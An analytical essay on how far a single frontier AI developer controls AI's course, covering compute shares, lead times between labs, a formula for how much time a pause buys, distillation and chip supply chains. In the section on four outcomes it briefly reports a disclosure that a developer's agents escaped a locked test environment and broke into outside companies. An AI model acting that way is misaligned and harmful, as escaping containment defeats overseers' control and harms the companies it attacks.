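# How much of AI's trajectory any single developer actually controls

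## What it would mean for one developer to control AI's course

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each decides when to train a new model, how to test it and whom to sell it to, but it competes with the others, often relies on rented chips, and faces governments that have begun to intervene. People inside and outside the industry disagree about how much any one company controls AI's course. The answer matters particularly for safety promises, because a company that offers to slow down or hold back a dangerous model may change a great deal or almost nothing.

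Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the dangers of AI "depend heavily on the choices" of its builders and of the societies around them. At the other end of the dispute, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), of the automation company Mechanize, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will end up with much the same technologies in much the same order whatever anyone chooses. Drago rejects this determinism in *Technocalvinism*. Amodei's claim and Mechanize's could both be true, since the first is about how dangerous AI systems will be and the second is about whether they will exist. Barnett and colleagues also concede that resistance can delay a technology, which matters because many safety commitments are meant to do that.

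### The developers, and how they make a model

A developer, or lab, is a company that trains its own general-purpose models, and a frontier developer is one whose models are among the most capable. As of December 2026, two American companies lead. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 top an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranked those two models first and second on a separate set of hard professional tasks, with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models some way behind. These three companies, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) are the five developers with the most computing power, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research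 group that tracks the industry. The leading Chinese labs, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, have fewer chips but build competitive models.

To make a model, a developer needs chips, very large collections of text, code and images, and researchers who look for better methods. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI processor. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI labs spend most of their computing budget on experiments rather than on the final training of the model that customers will use.

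Training then runs in stages. During pretraining, the model makes predictions about its data, and after each mistake an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. Whoever has a copy of the weights has the model. In post-training, the developer shapes the raw model to follow instructions, reason at length and decline some requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Finally, the developer may use the new model only in-house, sell access to it, or publish the weights for anyone to download. It cannot take back weights that it has published.

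### Four outcomes, four degrees of control

AI's trajectory covers at least four outcomes: when particular capabilities arrive, how safe a developer's own models are, who holds powerful systems, and what norms and laws govern them. A developer has far more control over some of these than over others.

A developer has most say over the safety of its own models. According to Amodei, the builder decides which safeguards to add and how to test them, how carefully to train, how much effort to put into seeing what goes on inside the model, and whether to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Competitors can make caution harder, but they do not make these decisions. Making them does not guarantee that a model will behave as the developer wants. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its own agents, over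 which it had full authority, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies.

A developer also decides who gets its models, though the effect may wear off. When Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on sale in November 2026, it kept a less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, for vetted groups (Linford 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos, but not who uses other models that are about as good. Models with published weights trail closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If that gap persists, restricting a model like Mythos limits access to that level of hacking ability for roughly half a year, after which anyone can download an equivalent.

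A single developer has even less control over norms and law. In an earlier essay, Amodei had proposed three steps for slowing AI. The first was to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Anthropic committed itself to that step alone. The second, common safety standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, needs the other companies to take part. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it also needs some help from government, because parts of it are legally difficult. The third needs agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic could argue for the second and third steps but could carry out only the first.

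Anthropic had complete control over the conditions in which its next model would begin training, but almost none over when dangerous capabilities arrive. It delayed the model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, according to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it moves the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even if it were too low by a factor of ten, the effect would be a month or less.

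### Causing, influencing and controlling

Much of the disagreement comes from treating causing, influencing and controlling an outcome as the same thing. A developer causes an outcome if, without its choice, the outcome would not have happened or would have happened at a different time. It influences an outcome if its choice shifts the odds, the date or the terms. Control is more demanding because the developer must be able to choose among several results and get the one it chose, whatever others do.

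OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in 2022 shows that a developer can change AI's course without controlling it. According to Epoch AI, the launch set off the investment boom in AI hardware. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled the next year. So OpenAI caused the boom, or at least caused it to start when it did. But three years later, OpenAI was using only about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and it had no way to stop the boom.

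The useful measure for all three relations is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens after a developer's choice and what would have happened had it chosen otherwise. Nobody observes the alternative outcome, so every estimate of the effect depends on a guess about what rivals would have done. This makes it hard to determine how much power one company has by studying only that company.

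### Where outcomes come from

Some of what happens in AI comes from a developer's own choices, such as Anthropic's handling of Mythos, and some comes from its dealings with rivals, suppliers and governments. Axios reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international system able to slow development, saying that competitive pressure kept any lab from slowing down alone. The rest comes from trends that would continue whatever one developer did. For instance, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power AI chips deliver per dollar has historically grown by about 30% a year.

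*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. If the model is even roughly right, whoever controls the growth of compute determines much of the pace of AI progress.

Demand for AI chips is the sum of what developers and their cloud suppliers buy, so the hardware trend each company faces depends partly on its own decisions and partly on those of other companies. At the end of 2025, the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20%, so hardware growth was then nearly independent of either company's decisions. That could change. In an Epoch AI illustration, the two start with a fifth of the total, expand their compute a third faster than the world does,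 and hold about 80% within five years. A company with 40% of all AI chips would have a substantial effect on the chip market.

A practical test of whether a trend is exogenous to a developer is whether it would continue if that developer stopped buying chips. When one lab gives up chips, another can use them. In 2026, for example, xAI rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic.

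### How much time a pause buys

A simple calculation helps to keep the claims about timing honest. Suppose that the leading developer is on the point of reaching some capability and decides to wait. It plans a delay of D months. The capability then arrives at the frontier, meaning at whichever developer gets there first, later by

min(p × D, C + F),

that is, by the smaller of the two quantities.

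The first quantity is the leader's own delay. Pass-through, written p, is the share of a planned delay by which the developer actually arrives later. It equals 1 if everything stops and later resumes where it left off. It is lower if research continues during the pause, or if the lab catches up afterwards using chips and ideas it has saved. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses this second possibility. Anthropic continued its research during its six-week delay. If Lifland's two to three days refers to the delay at Anthropic itself, p is about 0.05 to 0.07.

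The second quantity is the time until another developer reaches the leader's level. Catch-up time, C, is how long a follower would need to do this if the leader stopped and gave followers nothing more to copy. F is the number of months by which followers slow down in response, and it is negative if they speed up.

The raw lead, the time by which one developer's models are ahead of another's today, is easier to measure than C but is an unreliable substitute for it. Chinese models, for example, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The raw lead can understate C because followers keep up partly by using the leader's work. They rebuild its methods, hire its staff and train on its models' outputs (distillation). Several labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, and Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a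 follower needs several-fold. Without the leader's work, a follower who is two months behind may need four months to close the gap. The raw lead can also overstate C, because a rival with a strong unreleased model is closer than its products suggest.

Suppose the leader plans a six-month delay with full pass-through, the catch-up time is two months and followers don't react. The leader is ready after six months but a follower is ready after two, so the actual delay is two months. With a catch-up time of four months, it is four. The table shows some variations, with D, C, F and the result in months.

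| D | p | C | F | Later arrival | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | A follower arrives first |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | A follower arrives first |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 | A follower speeds up and arrives first |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | The leader's own plan |
| 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | The leader makes up half the time |

Once followers set the limit, a longer pause adds nothing. If C is two months and followers don't react, a planned twelve-month pause gains the same two months as a planned six-month pause. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that a developer that slows down while ahead is "burning a lead", and that "you only have as much time as your lead has bought you"; if it slows down for longer than that, it is dropping out of the race.

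In the third row, one month is lost to leakage, the part of one actor's restraint that others cancel by doing more. The rest of the shortfall, from six months to four, occurs because followers carry on as before. An agreement not to exploit a rival's pause would recover the month lost to leakage, but not the other two.

The formula counts the months of delay but does not account for which developer leads afterward. In the first row, a different developer reaches the capability, and if that developer is less careful, a two-month delay may not justify the more careful one losing its lead. The formula also leaves out what anyone does with the time. It assumes that the leader stops just short of the capability, but a pause years earlier would give both sides more time to catch up or fall behind.

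It also does not apply to a lab that is not in the lead. If such a lab stops altogether, the frontier will advance as before unless the leader reacts. Stopping may still matter indirectly. If the nearest follower drops out, the next lab needs longer to catch up, so a leader that wants to wait can wait longer.

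## Measured differences between labs: performance and lead times

Researchers can measure how far apart the labs' models are today, and how much of the gap comes from computing power and how much from better methods. They can't observe how long catching up would take while the leader keeps working. The source of a lead matters for control because a lab can keep its own ideas to itself, at least for a while, but anyone who buys as many chips can overcome a lead that came from buying more of them.

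### What makes one model better than another

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for lucky guesses. They also had an estimate of its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. They then fitted this equation:

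logit(score) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

- The left side is the score converted to log-odds, the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.
- β₀ is a constant that sets the starting level.
- β is the gain from ten times as much compute. The estimate is 0.79, enough to lift a model from 50% to about 69%.
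- The period effect is a bonus common to all models from the same stretch of nine to twelve months. It stands for shared progress, meaning better methods that the whole field uses.
- The developer effect is the constant advantage of one company's models over those of small developers. This is the "secret sauce" of the title.
- The model effect is whatever remains, such as a successful round of fine-tuning or a focus on one kind of task.

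Each of these effects is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.79), where x is the size of the effect. The bonus for the last period is 0.69, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score halves about every seven months. Earlier decompositions by Ho and colleagues (2024) and Sanderson and colleagues (2025) also found that better algorithms achieve more with the same compute.

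The differences between companies are larger. Nvidia and Microsoft, the most efficient developers, used their compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek used its compute only 2.3 times as efficiently. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the standard errors are nearly as large as the estimates, so the data can't establish that either had an efficiency advantage. Models from the same company also differ widely. Even after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

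Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to divide the variation in models' scores among several factors. These factors often overlap. For instance, some companies mostly train large models, so part of the variation could be attributed to either the company or compute. In a calculation that adds factors one at a time, the shared part is attributed to whichever comes first, so the Shapley method averages the results over every possible order. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores, the company for about 18%, shared progress for about 3% and the individual model for the remaining 47%.

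Mertens and colleagues put the company share at 14 to 18% in their introduction but at 14 to 34% in their results section. They don't explain the discrepancy, but it probably comes from the choice of samples. The company share is about 18% among all the models and about 14% among 122 models from major developers, which gives the narrower range. They also split those 122 models into higher-compute and lower-compute halves, and including these halves raises the top of the range to 34%. Models within each half are more similar in compute, so differences in compute can explain less of the variation.

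The paper's best-known figure, that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues added up the terms of the equation for the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute made up 77% of the total for the Meta model and 88% for the OpenAI one. The change between the two models is easier to interpret than these shares, because it doesn't depend on where one sets the zero point for compute. The score rose from 30% to 85%, or 2.5 in log-odds, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. The extra compute contributed 2.9, enough on its own to produce the entire gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the companies 0.3, but 1.3 was lost because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 was by Meta's.

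That result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose compute is an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. When Mertens and colleagues dropped the 16 models with such estimates, DeepSeek V3 became the best model of the last period, and the growth in frontier compute shrank from 5,000-fold to about 80-fold. Compute then contributed 1.5 in log-odds and shared progress 0.7, so the ratio between them fell from about four to one to about two to one. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the published components in this version don't add up to the published total. Compute was still the largest contributor, as it was when they repeated the analysis on a mathematics test.

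Away from the frontier, methods matter much more. Among major developers, the compute needed by the smallest model able to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, with company methods and shared progress contributing about equally. With small developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. A company's ingenuity therefore seems to have done more to reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities than to create new ones, so a lab has less control over who can eventually run a capability than over who has it first.

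### From compute to control

Compute explains most of what the best models can do, but labs choose how much of it to use. OpenAI, for example, chose to train GPT-4.5 on thousands of times as much compute as Meta had used for Llama 2. Money and chip supply limit such choices, but within those limits the study implies that a lab has a great deal of power over its own place in the ranking. If OpenAI had declined to scale up, another company with enough chips might have done so a few months later. A regression on released models cannot test that possibility, so the study doesn't show whether a single lab has power over the frontier.

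Inventors also get no credit in this accounting for ideas that spread. Mertens and colleagues give the transformer as an example of shared progress. Google researchers invented this neural-network design, which nearly all current language models use. Once everyone has adopted such a method, it raises every developer's score and shows up in the period effect. Epoch AI notes that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Each of those companies may have moved the whole field forward, but the equation would count that gain in the period effect, not as the company's contribution. The inventor's counterfactual effect is how long it would have taken someone else to have the same idea, and benchmark scores don't measure that.

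The estimate of shared progress may also be too low for the largest labs. Epoch AI points out that some innovations, such as the transformer, save more compute for developers that use more of it. The main equation assumes instead that progress multiplies everyone's compute equally. When Mertens and colleagues relaxed this assumption, compute appeared to become more productive over time, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

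The share of variation that a factor explains can understate or overstate its causal effect. If five labs trained their next models on identical amounts of compute, compute would explain none of the differences between those models, yet any of the labs would still do much worse with a tenth of its chips. But according to Epoch AI, labs with the most compute probably also employ the best researchers, so some of the effect of talent may be attributed to compute. The developer effect captures only advantages that stay constant over the whole period. If a company's methods improved faster than everyone else's, most of that improvement would be counted as unexplained variation.

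The data also stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Mertens and colleagues report that including the ten they had excluded would have made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, on about 86 times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5 six months later, yet the two models have nearly the same overall score. Over those six months, shared progress at the rate Mertens and colleagues found would account for only about a twofold difference in compute. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and training compute leaves out what a reasoning model uses when it answers. Still, the gap is too wide for compute to be the main reason Kimi K2.5 matches Grok 4.

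### How far apart the labs are

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 top the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which allows comparisons between models that have taken different tests. On this scale, the original GPT-4 from March 2023 scores about 126 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The table gives the best scores of five labs at the end of April 2026, with Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

| Lab | Model | Score | Range | Points behind |
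|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 | 3.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 | 4.2 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | 7.8 |

All five ranges overlap. Some of the uncertainty probably affects every model alike, so the order may be firmer than the ranges suggest, but a gap of one or two points is still weak evidence of a real difference. On these scores, the lead passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI 23 days later, to Google again in February 2026 and back to OpenAI two weeks later. An earlier version of the index had Google's Gemini 3 Pro ahead of the model that displaced it in December. In both versions, the best American labs were so close that an ordinary product release could change the leader.

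Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the five-point gap amounts to a little over four months of progress.

Those four months are how long the frontier would normally have taken to gain five points. But by 17 November, eight days after the release of Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it at the top of the index that Hong used. OpenAI already had a better model nearly ready when Fable 5.2 came out, which no comparison of released products could have revealed. If Anthropic had stopped on the day it took the record, expecting to stay ahead for four months, it would have been wrong by almost the full four months.

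Converting points into months also depends on how fast the frontier is assumed to move. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures. If the frontier now gains 28 points a year, five points equal only about two months of progress. Progress also comes in jumps. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, whose values are read off a chart by eye, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored about eight points more in April 2026 than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. At 14 points a year, that gain would take nearly seven months.

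Another method avoids the conversion by finding when the frontier first reached the follower's current level. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to reach that level on Epoch AI's scores, five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap to the best model widened from 6.1 points to 7.8. The gap in months stayed at five because the new release did not change the date when the frontier first reached 151.6.

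scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, uses the term "backward-looking gap" for the raw lead and "forward-looking gap" for something close to the catch-up time. Most published figures are backward-looking, since the other kind requires a forecast of the follower's compute, talent and speed.

Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, whose average uses scores through December 2025. More recently, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. The gap between open-weight and closed models overlaps with the Chinese one, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

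The size of this gap depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists four of the estimates in the table below. The others come from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses a composite index from the company Artificial Analysis, and *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks.

| Test | Months behind closed models | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
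| ECI | 3 | October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| ECI | 4 | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 | June 2026 | yaroslavvb |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | 7 | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking ability | 6–7 | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 | Undated | *How far behind are open models* |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 | Undated | *How far behind are open models* |

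On public benchmarks and general indices, followers appear to be three to six months behind the leader. On tests with private questions, the gap is about twice as long. This is probably in part because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can practise on, which makes followers look closer than they are. For a safety decision, the relevant gap is in the specific ability that worries the developer. In hacking, for example, the gap is longer than it is on general indices.

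### How ideas travel between labs

Trailing labs can use the leading lab's work through publications, staff moves and distillation (training on the outputs of the leader's models), but these channels differ in speed and in how much they favour trailing labs.

Even incomplete publication helps rivals catch up. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with limited public information, but according to Epoch AI a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Rivals also learn from a release that something is possible, which may be enough for them to start working on it seriously, as they did after the first reasoning model. But a lab that learns of an idea still has to work out the details and then train a new model with it. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for that training run. On that assumption, even a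 lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would fall further behind for three months before it had a model that used it.

The speed at which ideas spread through hiring is harder to measure, and largely unknown, because outsiders can't see the transfer. A researcher who changes employers can bring unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed, and use it immediately. It is clearer that researchers move in both directions. Some have left OpenAI for the French lab Mistral, for example, but richer labs also hire from poorer ones. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for local prices. Big labs can also read small labs' papers, and DeepSeek has published several useful methods. The spread of ideas therefore doesn't necessarily help followers more than leaders.

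Distillation favours followers, and it can be quick because it doesn't take much data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with about four billion tokens of text, and Epoch AI thinks the Chinese lab MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. How much ability transfers depends on the size of the model being trained. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A version distilled into a model with 32 billion weights scored 73%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 29%.

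The evidence conflicts on how much distillation contributes to the strongest models. Epoch AI's guess that it cuts compute several-fold draws on a few uneven cases, including the open model Olmo 3, for which distillation was only part of the method. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that distillation from American models can have played only a small part in Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came second and third on two overall rankings. It attributes the model's performance to Moonshot's skill at the ordinary work of data, algorithms and training. If this is right, a leader that cut off access to its models' outputs would lengthen its lead only a little. Epoch AI also notes that distilled models may do better on well-known benchmarks than in general use, which fits the longer gaps on private tests.

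None of this fully replaces compute. Epoch AI doubts that copying and distillation together can make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage. MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) spend much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy the leader's finished methods.

A leading lab can partly control how much rivals learn from it by publishing less, paying its staff to stay and limiting who may use its best models. These measures lengthen its lead, but a lab that stops training does not automatically take any of them. During an ordinary pause, rivals could still hire the leader's staff and query the models it had already put on sale. They would probably catch up sooner than a calculation would imply if it assumed they learned nothing from the leader.

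### Whether AI-assisted research lengthens leads

Labs now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If better models speed up research, the leading lab could widen its lead. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

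METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

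When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the main figure overstates the acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 may understate the acceleration. METR said it would not be surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This seems to conflict with the account from Mertens and colleagues, in which compute drives the frontier and methods follow some way behind. Both could be right about their own periods, since the Mertens dataset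 ends in March 2025 and the acceleration METR describes begins that October. Compute may also still contribute in another way, because a lab that runs thousands of AI agents on research problems needs chips that don't count as training compute.

The effect of acceleration on a lead depends on which labs accelerate. If two labs start level and only one doubles its pace, after a year the faster lab will have made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the slower lab 12. The faster lab will have passed the slower lab's current level six months earlier, so its raw lead will be six months. But the slower lab, at its own pace, would need another twelve months to reach the faster lab's level. The catch-up time is twice the raw lead, so the faster lab could pause for far longer than the published gap suggests before being caught. If both labs double their pace, they stay level. If one was already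 behind, it will cover the same distance in half the time, so a catch-up time of four months becomes two.

The gap between open and closed models on the ECI widened from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, as one would expect if the best-equipped labs were pulling away. But the change is small, and export controls or differences in chip supply could equally have caused it. The gap between the two leading labs shows no sign of widening. OpenAI matched Anthropic's record within eight days in November 2026, after a year in which Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. OpenAI has strong models of its own to do research with, so its pace may have risen by a similar amount.

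Epoch AI attributes the acceleration it found by April 2026 to reasoning models, a method that many labs quickly adopted. When a method spreads like this, it speeds up the field and leaves the gaps between labs much the same. An unreleased model, however, helps only the lab that has it. A developer therefore affects the length of its lead when it decides whether to sell its best model or keep it for its own researchers. A lab that withholds a model from the public for safety reasons may increase its lead if it continues to use the model internally.

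METR's findings also cast doubt on how well a lab knows its own speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Estimating a rival's speed is even harder. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. The company evidently believes its methods are worth copying. Its secrecy may well protect its lead, but also deprives outsiders of the data they would need to estimate how long that lead is.

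## Chips, capital and customers: what industry accounts show

Anthropic rents most of the chips it uses to train and run Claude from companies that sell competing models. Those companies depend on chip designers, chip factories and power utilities. Any of these suppliers can refuse to sell, and a refusal early in the supply chain can hold back every developer.

### Who can refuse whom

The supply chain for AI chips begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, following designs from companies such as Nvidia. Cloud companies then install the chips in data centres and rent them to labs.

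| Step | Main suppliers | Who can refuse whom |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | One for the most advanced type (ASML) | ASML or the Dutch government can refuse a chip factory |
| Chip fabrication | One dominant company (TSMC), with Samsung and Intel as smaller alternatives | TSMC can refuse a chip designer or make it wait |
| Memory for AI chips | Three (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | A memory maker can favour one chip designer over another |
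| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 60% of AI computing power, then mainly Google and Amazon | Nvidia can refuse a cloud company; Google and Amazon can keep their own chips |
| Cloud capacity | Five companies own 71% of AI compute | A cloud company can refuse a lab or serve its own lab first |
| Electricity | Many, but often only one utility at a given site | A utility or local authority can refuse a data centre |

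A sole supplier still needs its customers. ASML would lose much of its revenue if it cut off TSMC, so the most important refusals to sell at the top of the supply chain have come from governments. The Dutch government, for example, does not let ASML sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China.

Labs have more room to switch between chip designs. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns its work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The software protects Anthropic from a dispute with any one of them, but not from trouble at TSMC, which makes chips for all four.

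Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. OpenAI got most of its capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic relied mostly on Google and Amazon.

Electricity has many suppliers, but a data centre can't easily switch between them. In January 2026, the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns that contracted capacity doesn't necessarily have power and permits, at a time when local opposition to data centres is growing. A lab may therefore have signed for chips it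 can't use for months.

### One lab's share of the total

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. This is the largest share it can estimate with much confidence for a single lab, though Google DeepMind may have had more. The range reflects uncertainty about how many of the chips sold were running. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were in use, and OpenAI's 1.7 million made up 11% of them. If they take six months, OpenAI's share was 14%. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least 1 million H100s, or 6 to 8% of those in use.

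A lab's share of the growth in compute matters more than its share of the existing stock, because it limits how much the lab could slow that growth. During 2025, OpenAI's compute rose from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s to 1.7 million, while the total sold tripled to 20 million, so OpenAI accounted for about a tenth of the increase. If OpenAI had added nothing that year and nobody else had taken the chips, the world's stock would have grown 2.8-fold instead of threefold.

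The two leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, are growing faster than the industry. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected each lab's computing power to quadruple again that year while the world's tripled. On those figures, OpenAI would end 2026 with roughly 13 to 20% of the world's computing power.

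The industry is growing fast enough to outweigh most single decisions. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

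Cloud companies pay for most of this expansion. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Bogaart and colleagues note that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4. Epoch AI expected this spending alone to bring AI's share of world output close to 1% in 2026. Capital spending now takes up most of these companies' operating profits, so their existing businesses can't keep funding increases at this rate.

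### If one lab buys less

When a lab gives up chips, what happens to them depends on whether other buyers are waiting. In 2026 there were other buyers, as demand for chips was high. The hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, and in November Epoch AI's overview of the market still described demand as exceeding supply.

Suppose factories can deliver the equivalent of 20 million H100s next year and buyers want 24 million at the going price. If one lab cancels an order for 2 million, the remaining buyers still want 22 million, so the factories sell all 20 million and total capacity doesn't fall. Chips would go unsold only if the cancellation exceeded the 4 million of unmet demand.

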